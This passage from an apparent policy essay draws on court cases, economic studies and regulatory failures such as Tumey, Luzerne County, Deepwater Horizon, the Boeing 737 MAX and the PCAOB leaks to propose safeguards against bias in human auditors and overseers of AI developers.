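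The hope of a better job can make someone work harder and still bias a few of their decisions, as studies of credit rating analysts show. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, who found that analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined. Kempf found an effect of about the same size in another group of analysts, but those analysts were also more accurate overall.

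The difference between the SEC and the patent office probably depends on whom a strict decision hurts. An SEC lawyer who wins hard cases hurts the companies she pursues, but shows defence firms a skill they can sell. When an examiner refuses a patent, the law firm that applied for it has to disappoint its own client. The firm also knows who made the decision, because the patent office prints the examiner's name on the cover sheet of its letters. Leniency is most likely to help an official's later career when a strict decision hurts the future employer and the employer can see who made it.

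An AI developer may reward auditors for both rigour and leniency, since it wants to know about flaws but would rather keep them private. An auditor who wants a job there could search hard, tell the developer everything in private and then write a mild public conclusion. Counting the flaws the auditor found would not reveal this bias, since the auditor did find them.

Other employers can reverse an auditor's incentive to soften a report. In the earlier example, softening a report raised the chance of a job at the developer by 10 percentage points, and the job was worth an extra $3 million. Suppose a harsh but sound report would raise the chance of an equally good job at an insurer or a government agency by 15 points. Softening the report would then reduce the auditor's overall chance of getting such a job by 5 points, an expected loss of $150,000. The incentive reverses only if these other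 jobs exist and pay about as well, which is a good reason for governments and insurers to hire people with auditing skills.

### Fixed terms and cooling-off periods

A *fixed term* sets in advance how long an overseer serves. It gives less protection than it seems to if someone can renew it, as Italy's mayors could. A non-renewable term removes the pressure to please whoever decides on renewal, but it makes the overseer's next job more important, because everyone knows when the overseer will need one. Brazil's councillors mostly avoid these problems because they serve until a mandatory retirement age. But their departures tend to come in election years, which suggests that some return to politics.

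A *cooling-off period* is a time during which former overseers may not work for the companies they oversaw. A short ban may have little effect. If a job at a developer is worth an extra $300,000 a year for ten years, a one-year wait reduces the total gain from $3 million to $2.7 million. The ban is more effective if the developer won't keep the job open, or if the auditor's knowledge goes out of date quickly, as it may in AI.

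The ban must also cover the right employers. Patent examiners were lenient to firms that merely might have hired them, and a ban on joining the firms whose applications they had decided would miss some of those firms. In AI, a ban could instead be too broad, because there are so few frontier developers that a ban on working for any of them would exclude an auditor from many of the best jobs in the field.

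Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for such bans. Talented people may refuse to join an agency if they can't use the experience afterwards, and those who do join may work less hard. Their data can't be used to compare these drawbacks with the benefit of less leniency. Long bans therefore make more sense for the few people who sign off the conclusions than for everyone who runs a test, and the agency would have to pay them enough to make up for the jobs they give up.

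A cooling-off period also does nothing about what people do while they are still looking for a job. The case of staff at the American audit regulator who sought jobs at KPMG shows that an overseer seeking a job can offer more than a mild report. Requiring auditors to disclose job discussions and leave the case immediately would address this more directly.

### Removal for cause in American law

Protection from dismissal matters most when the overseer is part of the government. For most of a century, Congress protected the heads of expert commissions by allowing only *removal for cause*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. The statute allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

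The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner without giving a cause. The Court had held in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president could generally dismiss executive officials at will, but it distinguished the FTC by describing its work as mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Courts at first applied the 1935 decision broadly to boards with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Later rulings narrowed it. During Donald Trump's first term, the Court let him fire the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the agency was run by a single director rather than a board, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*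 (2026).

In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court was overruling it.

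The majority argued that the constitution gives executive power to one president, and that voters can hold a president accountable only for officials he can dismiss. It quoted James Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that officials should form a "chain of dependence" leading up to the president and through him to the public. Madison also wanted each department to have a will of its own. The two positions are compatible because he wanted independence between the branches of government and obedience within the executive branch. They are less useful for deciding how to treat an expert body that must report unwelcome findings to the executive.

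Slaughter replied that Congress had long relied on the old rule when it set up agencies, and that it could reasonably require a president to have cause to remove some officials. The majority thought this argument had no limit, since it would let Congress take control of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. It also doubted that agencies free of the president are independent, because they often end up serving Congress instead.

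The accountability argument is strongest for policy decisions, such as how much risk from AI a country should accept, because voters should be able to remove the people who make them. A president's approval doesn't make a factual finding, such as whether a model broke into a test network, more reliable. This is another reason to keep the testers apart from the people who set the standard, but the ruling makes it hard to protect the testers if they also have powers like the FTC's.

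A president can now dismiss the members of such a body for disagreeing with him. If Congress created an AI commission that wrote binding rules, investigated developers and took them to court, its members would almost certainly be in the same position as Slaughter. The ruling does not let a president change a test result himself, but a commissioner who expects to be fired for an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it. If she doesn't, the president can replace her, though the Senate must approve her successor.

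The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it accepted that some offices Congress creates may have none. A body that only tested models and published the results might argue that it has no executive power, but that argument might not succeed. The Court also left open the position of judges on specialised courts outside the regular federal judiciary, which a tribunal for disputes about AI findings might resemble.

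The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, may be another exception. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that Trump had tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, and that the government asked the Supreme Court to order her removal while her lawsuit continued. The Court refused by five votes to four, according to Michigan Public, so she stays in office until the lower courts decide her case. In *Slaughter*, the majority said that the Federal Reserve may be different to the extent that it follows the tradition of the early national banks, and a new AI agency would have no comparable history.

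### A protected office in Brazil

Brazil's audit councillors have nearly all the protections that the FTC's commissioners lost. Their courts have their own budgets and staff. A governor who dislikes a decision cannot dismiss the councillor who made it and has to wait for a vacancy to respond, while an American president can now respond to an unwelcome finding at once.

Job security also protects unsuitable appointees. Hidalgo and colleagues cite a report by Transparency Brazil, a campaign group, which found that 60% of councillors across the country's audit courts had been elected politicians and another 17% were relatives of politicians. About 20% had faced criminal charges or convictions. The elected branches cannot remove councillors once they are appointed, so an unsuitable one may go on judging municipalities for decades.

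Italy chooses municipal auditors by draw, so nobody can appoint an ally. The council, which is the body under audit, can still dismiss an auditor if it proves a failure of duty. The three-year term limits the damage a bad draw can do. A similar system for AI would need a long list of qualified people. It would also need someone other than the developer to decide whether an auditor had failed, because a developer should not have even the council's limited power over its auditor.

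## Court cases and studies of powers to detain, seize and reward

The auditors in Gujarat and Italy could only report what they found. Other overseers can also jail a suspect, seize property or keep part of a fine, and an AI overseer might have the power to stop a model's release. Limits on these powers protect the accused and also affect whether the findings are correct. An overseer who earns money from a finding has a reason to look for it and to accept weak evidence. An overseer who has already detained somebody or halted a release has a reason to prove that decision right, because finding no wrongdoing would make the decision look like a mistake.

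### Mayors who judged the cases that funded them

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerns a trial held by the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village. In 1923 the village had about 1,100 residents, in a county of more than half a million people. Ohio's Prohibition law let village mayors try alcohol offences from anywhere in their county without a jury. Officers arrested Tumey in a different village on a warrant from North College Hill's mayor, Pugh. Pugh convicted him of possessing alcohol, fined him $100, the legal minimum, and ordered him to prison until he paid. A prisoner earned 60 cents a day towards the debt, so working off the fine alone would have taken more than five months.

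Pugh received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have got nothing for an acquittal. The prosecutor took 10% of each fine, and the deputies and detectives who found the evidence took 15%. Between May and December 1923 the court collected over $20,000 in fines, nearly $9,000 of which went to the state, and Pugh earned $696.35 on top of his salary. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the scheme, he replied that he would keep the court going only if the village needed the money.

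The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the payments might tempt an ordinary person in Pugh's position to convict on too little evidence. It did not ask whether Pugh had misjudged the evidence. Ohio argued that $12 was too little to influence anyone. The Court accepted that some mayors would ignore the money, but it would not let a defendant's rights depend on the mayor being unusually honourable. Ohio also argued that sharing the fines encouraged enforcement where city police were neglecting it. It probably did, since the village's detectives brought in cases from all over the county, but a share of the fine encourages a wrongful conviction as much as a correct one.

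Other places paid judges in ways that gave them less reason to convict. Under an English law of 1388, justices of the peace drew four shillings a day from a pool of fines, whether or not they convicted anyone. Virginia paid its lower courts half the usual fee when they acquitted, which would have cut Pugh's gain from convicting Tumey from $12 to $6.

Forty-five years later, in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that a judge can face an unconstitutional temptation even if he keeps none of the money. The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, had fined a man $50 for each of two traffic offences. The mayor was responsible for the village's finances, and his court brought in between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue in each year from 1964 to 1968. Justice William Brennan wrote that such a mayor might become "partisan to maintain the high level of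 contribution" from his court.

The village's police chief, whom the mayor had appointed, testified that he charged people under a village ordinance instead of state law whenever he had the choice. Fines went to the village under the ordinance and to the county under state law. The money therefore probably influenced which charges people faced, although neither case contains similar evidence about verdicts.

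Ohio pointed out that a convicted driver could get a new trial before a different judge. Brennan replied that people have a right to a neutral judge the first time, and that a possible reversal would not make the mayor any less eager to convict. An appeal might help an AI developer even less, because the developer could win months later and still have missed its launch.

The two dissenting justices objected that the mayor had no direct stake in the case. They thought the majority was assuming that mayors would often break their oaths, and preferred to look for unfairness case by case. Nobody had measured how often mayors convicted the innocent, but a defendant would find it very hard to prove that money had affected a particular verdict, so a case-by-case rule would leave most of the bias in place. Under *Withrow*, one body may generally both investigate and judge, but a strong financial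 interest can make that combination unlawful.

### Bail money in New Orleans

An overseer can also benefit from a decision that raises money he cannot spend on himself. *Caliste v. Cantrell* (Gregg Costa, 2019) is a federal appeals court's ruling on Harry Cantrell, the magistrate who set bail in New Orleans. Cantrell required about half the people who came before him to put up money before their release. Nearly all who could afford it bought a bond from a bail company, and 1.8% of the bond's value went into a fund for the court's expenses. Bond fees supplied 20% to 25% of what the fund spent. The fund paid Cantrell's secretaries, clerks and court reporters but not his salary, and he and the other 12 judges decided how to use it.

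Adrian Caliste, who faced two minor charges, took more than two weeks to raise the price of a bond, which was 12% or 13% of his $5,000 bail. The court's fund stood to gain $90 from the bond. Brian Gisclair never raised the money for a bond and spent over a month in jail.

Cantrell had only one vote in 13 on the fund, and he could point to *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928). In that case the Supreme Court let a mayor judge alcohol cases because he earned a fixed salary and was only one of five commissioners who controlled the town's money. Costa thought Cantrell was more like the mayor of Monroeville. Cantrell needed staff to do his job, and voters might remove him if he did it badly, so he had a personal interest in the fund.

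Costa also cited a Mississippi case that is closer to AI auditing. The state's justices of the peace earned a fee for each case, whoever won, but police and creditors could choose which justice to file with. A justice who ruled against them risked losing their future cases. An AI auditor on a flat fee has the same reason to please a developer that can hire someone else next time. The future fees at stake are the gain from rehiring in the incentive inequality.

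Caliste and Gisclair won a declaration that the New Orleans arrangement was unconstitutional, which was all they had asked for. Louisiana law still sent the bond fees to the judges' fund, and Costa suggested that the only cure might be to cut the link between the fees and the fund. The same court had ruled six days earlier on fines and fees, which provided about another quarter of the fund's income, according to the Fifth Circuit (2019). Louisiana later passed a law meant to fix the conflict in New Orleans, WWNO reported. But the rulings did not apply to the rest of the state, where judges still controlled similar funds and had spent some of the money on luxury cars and rooms at the Ritz Carlton, according to Type Investigations (2024).

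### Judges and detention centres in Luzerne County

The law set the mayor's reward in Tumey's case, but two judges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, took secret payments. Mark Ciavarella ran the juvenile court, and Michael Conahan was the county's president judge. They received nearly $3 million from the builder and the co-owner of two private detention centres, according to *United States v. Ciavarella* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania). The builder paid "referral fees" of $997,600 for the first centre, $1 million for the second and $150,000 for an extension. The co-owner paid another $590,000, which he disguised as rent for a Florida flat, and later sent $143,500 in boxes of cash.

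The payments in the scandal that newspapers called "kids for cash" were more like a share in the business than a price for each child. The two judges signed an agreement that guaranteed the first centre the county's young offenders for $1.314 million a year, and Conahan removed the funding for the county's own centre. Ciavarella then sent children to the private centres. He did not tell the children or their families about his financial interest, according to Justia's *United States v. Ciavarella* (2013).

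The Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010) found that in 2007 the county sent 25.8% of the juveniles it judged delinquent to live away from home, more than double the state average. In 54% of Ciavarella's cases from 2003 to 2008, the child had no lawyer.

It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Ciavarella was ignoring children's rights before the first payment. In 2001 an appeals court reversed him for sending a 13-year-old to detention without telling the boy he could have a lawyer. Ciavarella also believed in harsh punishment, or at least wanted people to think so, and told school assemblies that he would send offenders away. When pupils from those schools came to court, he asked whether they had thought he was kidding. Because he had promised the punishment in public, he could not be lenient without going back on his word. An AI overseer who announces that a model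 is dangerous before the tests are complete would have a similar problem.

Conahan also used his powers to protect the business from auditors. State officials had begun to examine the first centre's costs when its owners sued in December 2004, claiming that the state was about to release trade secrets. Conahan granted their requests, and the officials had to suspend the audit until an appeals court reversed him almost a year later. The final audit, published in January 2008, found that the county was paying about $2 million a year too much. A state official who told the county in 2007 that its detention numbers looked wrong received a formal reprimand. An AI overseer with the power to seal evidence or suspend tests could likewise keep other overseers from discovering its mistakes.

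Pennsylvania's Supreme Court threw out about 4,000 of Ciavarella's cases because it could not trust any decision he had made while taking money. They included the cases of children who had lawyers and children who never went to either private centre. Some of those decisions were probably right. If a government discovered that an AI overseer had taken secret payments, it would likewise have to doubt all of the overseer's findings, including the correct ones.

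A jury convicted Ciavarella on 12 of 39 counts, including racketeering and fraud, but acquitted him of most of the charges about individual payments. He was sentenced to 28 years in prison and ordered to pay about $1.17 million in restitution and forfeit $997,600. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania vacated three of the convictions because his lawyers had failed to argue that the charges came too late. Conahan pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy.

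In 2022, thirteen years after the victims sued, a judge ordered the two men to pay more than $200 million in damages to about 300 people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). The disgraced judges are unlikely to have that much money, so the roughly $25 million settlement with the builder and the co-owner may be worth more to the victims.

### Forfeiture, fines and laboratory fees

In the American court cases, judges had to decide only whether money might change a finding, not how often it does. Studies of police budgets come closer to measuring that. Many American states let police keep some of the property they seize from suspects, a practice called forfeiture. In *Finders Keepers* (2007), Baicker and Jacobson found that police made more drug arrests when they could keep more of what they seized. Local governments also cut police budgets as seizures rose, and police responded to what they would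 gain after those cuts.

Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, found that where officials could easily keep forfeited property, larger local government deficits were associated with more drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people. Drug arrests of white people did not rise in the same way, which makes a general increase in drug crime an unlikely explanation.

These studies are good evidence that overseers look harder for findings that bring them money, but weaker evidence that those findings are false, since many of the extra arrests may have been of guilty people. Even so, police who spend more time on drug cases have less time for burglaries. An AI overseer funded by fines might similarly concentrate on violations that are easy to prove, such as late paperwork, and neglect the risk that a model could cause a disaster.

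Crime laboratories have a more direct influence on whether a court convicts the right person. In *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (2013), Koppl and Sacks point out that many public laboratories in the United States get part of their funding from fees that defendants pay only if convicted. Koppl and Sacks argue that forensic scientists, police and prosecutors all have strong incentives to get convictions and weak incentives to make sure they have the right person.

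This is mainly an argument about incentives. Koppl and Sacks do not compare the error rates of laboratories that get these fees with those of laboratories that don't. An analyst also doesn't personally receive the fee and may never think about it. Still, the arrangement is unnecessary, because a state could pay laboratories the same amount for every test. Similarly, a company that tests AI models and charges for a second test after every failure gains from failing them, even if nobody intended this.

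### Paying people who report wrongdoing

Like the economic model of paid advocates, the False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, rewards someone other than the person who decides the case. A person who knows about a fraud can file a lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department then investigates and decides whether to join it. If the case succeeds, the informant usually gets between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. The judge's salary stays the same whoever wins. A court can make the informant pay the defendant's legal costs if the government did not join the case and the claim was clearly frivolous.

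Whistleblower awards seem to lead employees to reveal fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied fraud cases at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and awards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole gap.

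*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) deals with this problem better by using court rulings that had made awards easier or harder to get. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mostly attracted false reports, both shares should have fallen. Neither share perfectly measures whether reports are true, though, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it.

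A reward for reporting is of little use if nobody acts on the report. In September 2006, Pennsylvania's Judicial Conduct Board received an anonymous letter with 33 accusations, mostly against Conahan. The writer, who feared retaliation, included names, dates and case numbers. According to the Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice, the board's chief lawyer waited more than seven months to tell its members about the letter. They postponed a decision and never returned to it. The writer had been willing to report without a reward, so offering one would not have made the board act.

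A government could pay an employee who reports that an AI developer's safety claim is false, but only after an independent test confirms the report. The employee would have a reason to speak up, and the testers would earn the same whatever they found. A fixed award may be better than a share of the fine, because an employee who expects a share might wait for the violation to get worse.

### What a bounty does to 100 findings

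Suppose an overseer checks 100 safety claims, of which 5 are false. It catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones. On average it rejects 4.5 false claims and 9.5 true ones, so only about 32% of its rejections are correct. Although the overseer is fairly accurate, most of its rejections are wrong because true claims far outnumber false ones.

If the government then pays a bounty for each rejection, the checker may start counting every doubtful answer as a failure. The table uses the assumption that this doubles the wrongful rejections. None of the studies of police or laboratories measured this effect, so the real increase could be smaller or larger.

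| Arrangement | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| The bounty doubles wrongful rejections | 4.5 | 19 | 19% |
| The bounty also makes the checker catch every false claim | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| A second checker, who gets no bounty, must agree with the first | 4.05 | 1.9 | 68% |

The third row uses assumptions that favour the bounty, but the share still hardly improves because there was only half a false claim left to catch. In the last row, the first checker still gets the bounty and performs as in the second row, while a second checker has the original error rates and makes its mistakes independently. Adding the second checker removes most of the wrongful rejections, but the two together miss almost one false claim in five. The gain will be much smaller if they use the same tests.

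If each wrongful rejection stops a release and costs the developer $10 million, the 9.5 wrongful rejections made without a bounty cost $95 million in total. To offset that, each of the 4.5 correct rejections would have to prevent about $21 million of harm, or about $42 million with the bounty. A serious cyberattack could easily cost more than that, so an overseer that is usually wrong when it stops a release may still be worth having.

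Rewards for passing an audit can cause the opposite mistake. If a law protects certified developers from lawsuits, for example, developers have a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### Checks on an order that stops a release

The court cases suggest limits on an overseer that can stop a model's release, including a *stated evidence threshold*. Cantrell often set bail without finding out what the person could pay, and Ciavarella decided punishments by a formula he had announced in advance. In both courts, it was hard to check whether the decision suited the case. An order against a model should name the safety claim, the version of the model, the test and the result that justifies the halt. The overseer should publish the threshold before the test. It could reasonably require less evidence for a three-day halt than for a three-month one.

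A *time limit* matters because delay usually favours whoever ordered the hold. Gisclair was in jail for a month on a minor charge, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took more than eight months to turn down the first petition about Ciavarella's court. A halt on a release should end automatically unless the overseer produces enough evidence to renew it. The developer might withhold records until the halt expires, so the time limit should pause until it hands them over.

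The person who reviews an order should not be the one who issued it. *Ward* is a reason not to rely on a fair hearing much later, but an AI overseer may sometimes have to stop a release before a hearing is possible. Investigators could then halt the release for 72 hours, much like the short emergency detentions Montesquieu accepted, while a separate panel hears both sides. Reviewers can work quickly when they have clear authority. After the criminal charges in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court appointed Arthur Grim, a judge from another county, to examine Ciavarella's cases. Grim made his first recommendations, covering some 360 children, in about a month. A panel reviewing an AI release would also need access to the model, so that it could order its own tests instead of relying on the investigators' evidence.

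An AI overseer's fines should go to a national treasury that the overseer does not control. Paying them into a general fund is not always enough. The Monroeville mayor's court paid its fines into the village treasury and was still unconstitutional, because the village depended on the fines and the mayor ran the village. The legislature should also set the overseer's budget without counting on the fines. Otherwise it might cut the budget by the amount it expected the overseer to collect, as local governments did with police forfeitures, and the overseer would again need to find violations to fund itself.

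*Compensation for wrongful holds* should come from the same general fund. An overseer that had to pay out of its own budget would have a financial reason to defend a bad order or to avoid issuing a good one. Payment should depend on whether the order met the published threshold on the evidence available at the time. If the government paid whenever a halted model turned out to be safe, it would pay for 9.5 of the 14 rejections in the first row of the table, even if the checker had followed every rule. Someone independent should estimate the loss, since the developer has a reason to exaggerate it.

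These checks all take time, and sometimes delay costs more than error. If people are already using the model, the overseer should halt it before a hearing when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the safety claim is false, *h* is the daily harm if it is, and *c* is the daily cost of halting a model whose claim is true. At the 32% in the table, a halt that costs $1 million a day is worthwhile if an unsafe model would cause more than about $2.1 million of harm a day. At 19%, the harm would have to exceed about $4.2 million a day. A bounty makes emergency powers harder to justify because each alarm is less likely to be right.

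Before a release, there is usually more time for a hearing because the public is not yet exposed to the model. The exception is when a developer is about to publish the model's weights, the numbers people need to run their own copies. Nobody can recall those copies, so an order issued a day late may achieve nothing. A short halt can then be sensible even on fairly weak evidence.

Halting a release can also put the public at risk if the new model fixes a flaw in the one people already use, because attackers have longer to exploit that flaw. Before stopping such a release, the overseer should test both models, because the new one may fail the standard and still be safer than the current one.

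## Case reports: public overseers that failed

An official inquiry into a serious failure can trace how an overseer went wrong over many years, whereas a court usually looks at one case. Five such failures are relevant to overseeing AI developers. Two American agencies promoted an industry while regulating its safety. A third let a manufacturer's employees approve their own company's aircraft, and staff at a fourth body leaked confidential information to a firm that had hired them or might hire them. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted its own branch managers and then dismissed the reviewers it had hired to examine the cases. For each case, the questions are which jobs or careers overlapped, which finding went wrong, what reform followed, and whether it worked.

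### Promoting an industry while policing it

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and keeping it safe. The AEC tried to protect the public without requirements so strict that they would "inhibit the growth of the industry", according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's safety work. *Our History* also describes how a growing number of critics during the 1960s complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

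The AEC's two jobs probably also affected what the public learned. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the AEC re-estimated the harm from a worst-case reactor accident and found it would be worse than the AEC had published in 1957. The AEC did not release the new work until 1973.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work as the regulator in January 1975. A separate research agency took over the AEC's other work and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025).

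The NRC soon faced the same accusation as its predecessor, the AEC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reported that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This is not very surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules.

More recent pressure has come from outside the agency. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, which is close to the AEC's aim in the 1950s. The instruction is defensible, because delaying a safe reactor also does harm. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. After the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the other commissioners probably have no protection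 from dismissal either, so a president who wants more reactors can replace them even though promotion is no longer among the regulator's duties.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, was responsible for both raising money from offshore drilling and overseeing its safety. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. A single lease sale in 2008, which included the site of BP's Macondo well, drew $3.7 billion in bids. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded at the well on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill.

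The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Reports written for the MMS had warned that blowout preventers, which should seal a well in an emergency, were unreliable, but the department did not act on them. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) summarises charges that the MMS also issued deepwater permits in breach of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them.

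Some inspectors also had personal conflicts of interest. In May 2010 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that one MMS inspector had visited a company's platforms four times while he was arranging a job there, and had found no violations. The records of the patent examiners who favoured future employers show a similar pattern.

It is hard to say how much of the failure came from the revenue. Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, said the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety". But he also said the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked expertise, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Inspectors who didn't understand deepwater wells could have missed the danger even in an agency that collected no money.

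Ken Salazar, who ran the Interior Department, abolished the MMS after the spill and divided leasing, revenue and safety among separate organisations. The commission called this a significant improvement but thought it left deeper problems. Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, objected that the new offshore divisions still reported to the same official. Reilly had earlier objected more broadly that one department still collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules, according to Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010). In October 2011 the department went further and put leasing and safety in separate bureaus, but both still answered to its Secretary.

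No American offshore well has since released oil on a similar scale, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. The MMS had existed for 28 years before the disaster. If such disasters happen at random about once every 28 years, and the reform changed nothing, there is still a 59% chance of having none in the 15 years from October 2011 to October 2026. Smaller spills and near misses are more common, so they would be a better test.

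### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but has too few engineers to check every part of a new design. It therefore authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf, an arrangement it calls an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). At Boeing, these employees decide for the FAA whether a design meets the agency's rules, while Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

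Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. Two of the planes crashed, partly because of this flawed design, killing 346 people and leading to a 20-month grounding, according to Insurance Journal (2021).

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). In an earlier report, the inspector general found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS and raised the question of whether Boeing employees who worked for the FAA had faced undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020).

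The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An auditor who checked only for compliance with that process would therefore have passed the certification. Ending the FAA's delegation to Boeing might not have prevented the mistake either, because FAA engineers would still have depended on Boeing for information about the software.

But delegation meant that some of the people best placed to notice the gap worked for the company that would suffer from a delay. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that 737 MAX production staff had faced "relentless" schedule pressure. They also described specialist engineers whose warnings went unheeded during certification.

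In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees Boeing selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf. It also made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with them, but Boeing still pays them. In February 2021 the inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. The FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing were also struggling to balance this oversight with their own certification work.

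In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective and made 16 recommendations in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). The FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure.

Boeing may have influenced even tests that the FAA ran itself. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. Having a regulator run a test instead of the company's employees does little good if the company can still affect how the test subjects behave.

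The inspector general wanted the FAA to set measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before returning delegated work to the company. The FAA agreed to do so by the end of September 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. But in May 2025, four months before that deadline, it renewed Boeing's authorisation to do delegated work (its ODA) for three years. The FAA later let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, which clear individual planes to fly.

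The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. That is a sensible use of scarce inspectors if Boeing's employees can report problems honestly, but the inspector general had doubted that they could. A government with few AI experts would be tempted to make the same arrangement with AI developers.

### Inspection lists for KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, did not combine roles in this way, but it was weak because its inspectors could take jobs at the firms they inspected.

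KPMG, one of the largest of these firms, badly needed better inspection results. PCAOB inspectors had found fault with nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. KPMG recruited a PCAOB supervisor, Brian Sweet, and the SEC alleged that he copied confidential inspection files before leaving the PCAOB. A PCAOB inspector, Cynthia Holder, then passed him more material and later joined KPMG. A third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, allegedly leaked inspection plans to Holder while seeking a job at KPMG. The SEC claimed that he sent her "grocery lists" of the audits that inspectors would examine, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million*.

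KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. Inspections are useful partly because a small sample of audits can show how good the rest of a firm's work is. If 400 of a hypothetical firm's 1,000 audits are faulty and inspectors choose 50, they would expect to find 20 faulty ones, or 40%. If the firm learns about 30 of the 50 in advance and repairs them, the inspectors will find only about 8 faulty ones, or 16%, although the true share across the firm has fallen only to 38.8%.

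The leaks therefore affected more than the audits on the lists, because they could make the whole firm look better than it was. Similarly, a developer that learned which test questions an AI auditor would use could make its model look better than it is by training it on those questions.

In January 2018, the Justice Department charged six people over the leaks, and in 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to training exams. Some of those exams covered training that the SEC had ordered in 2017 after earlier misconduct, so the 2017 order had not prevented further misconduct. The SEC was still bringing cases over the leaks in 2021, when a former KPMG official agreed to an order.

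The SEC also reformed the PCAOB, replacing all five members of its board in December 2017. It's hard to tell whether the changes worked, because the leaks were exposed by a source inside KPMG, not by the PCAOB's own controls. A similar leak today might stay hidden if nobody reported it. The PCAOB's position has also become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, though the final law left that out. The PCAOB's chair stepped down that year at the SEC's request.

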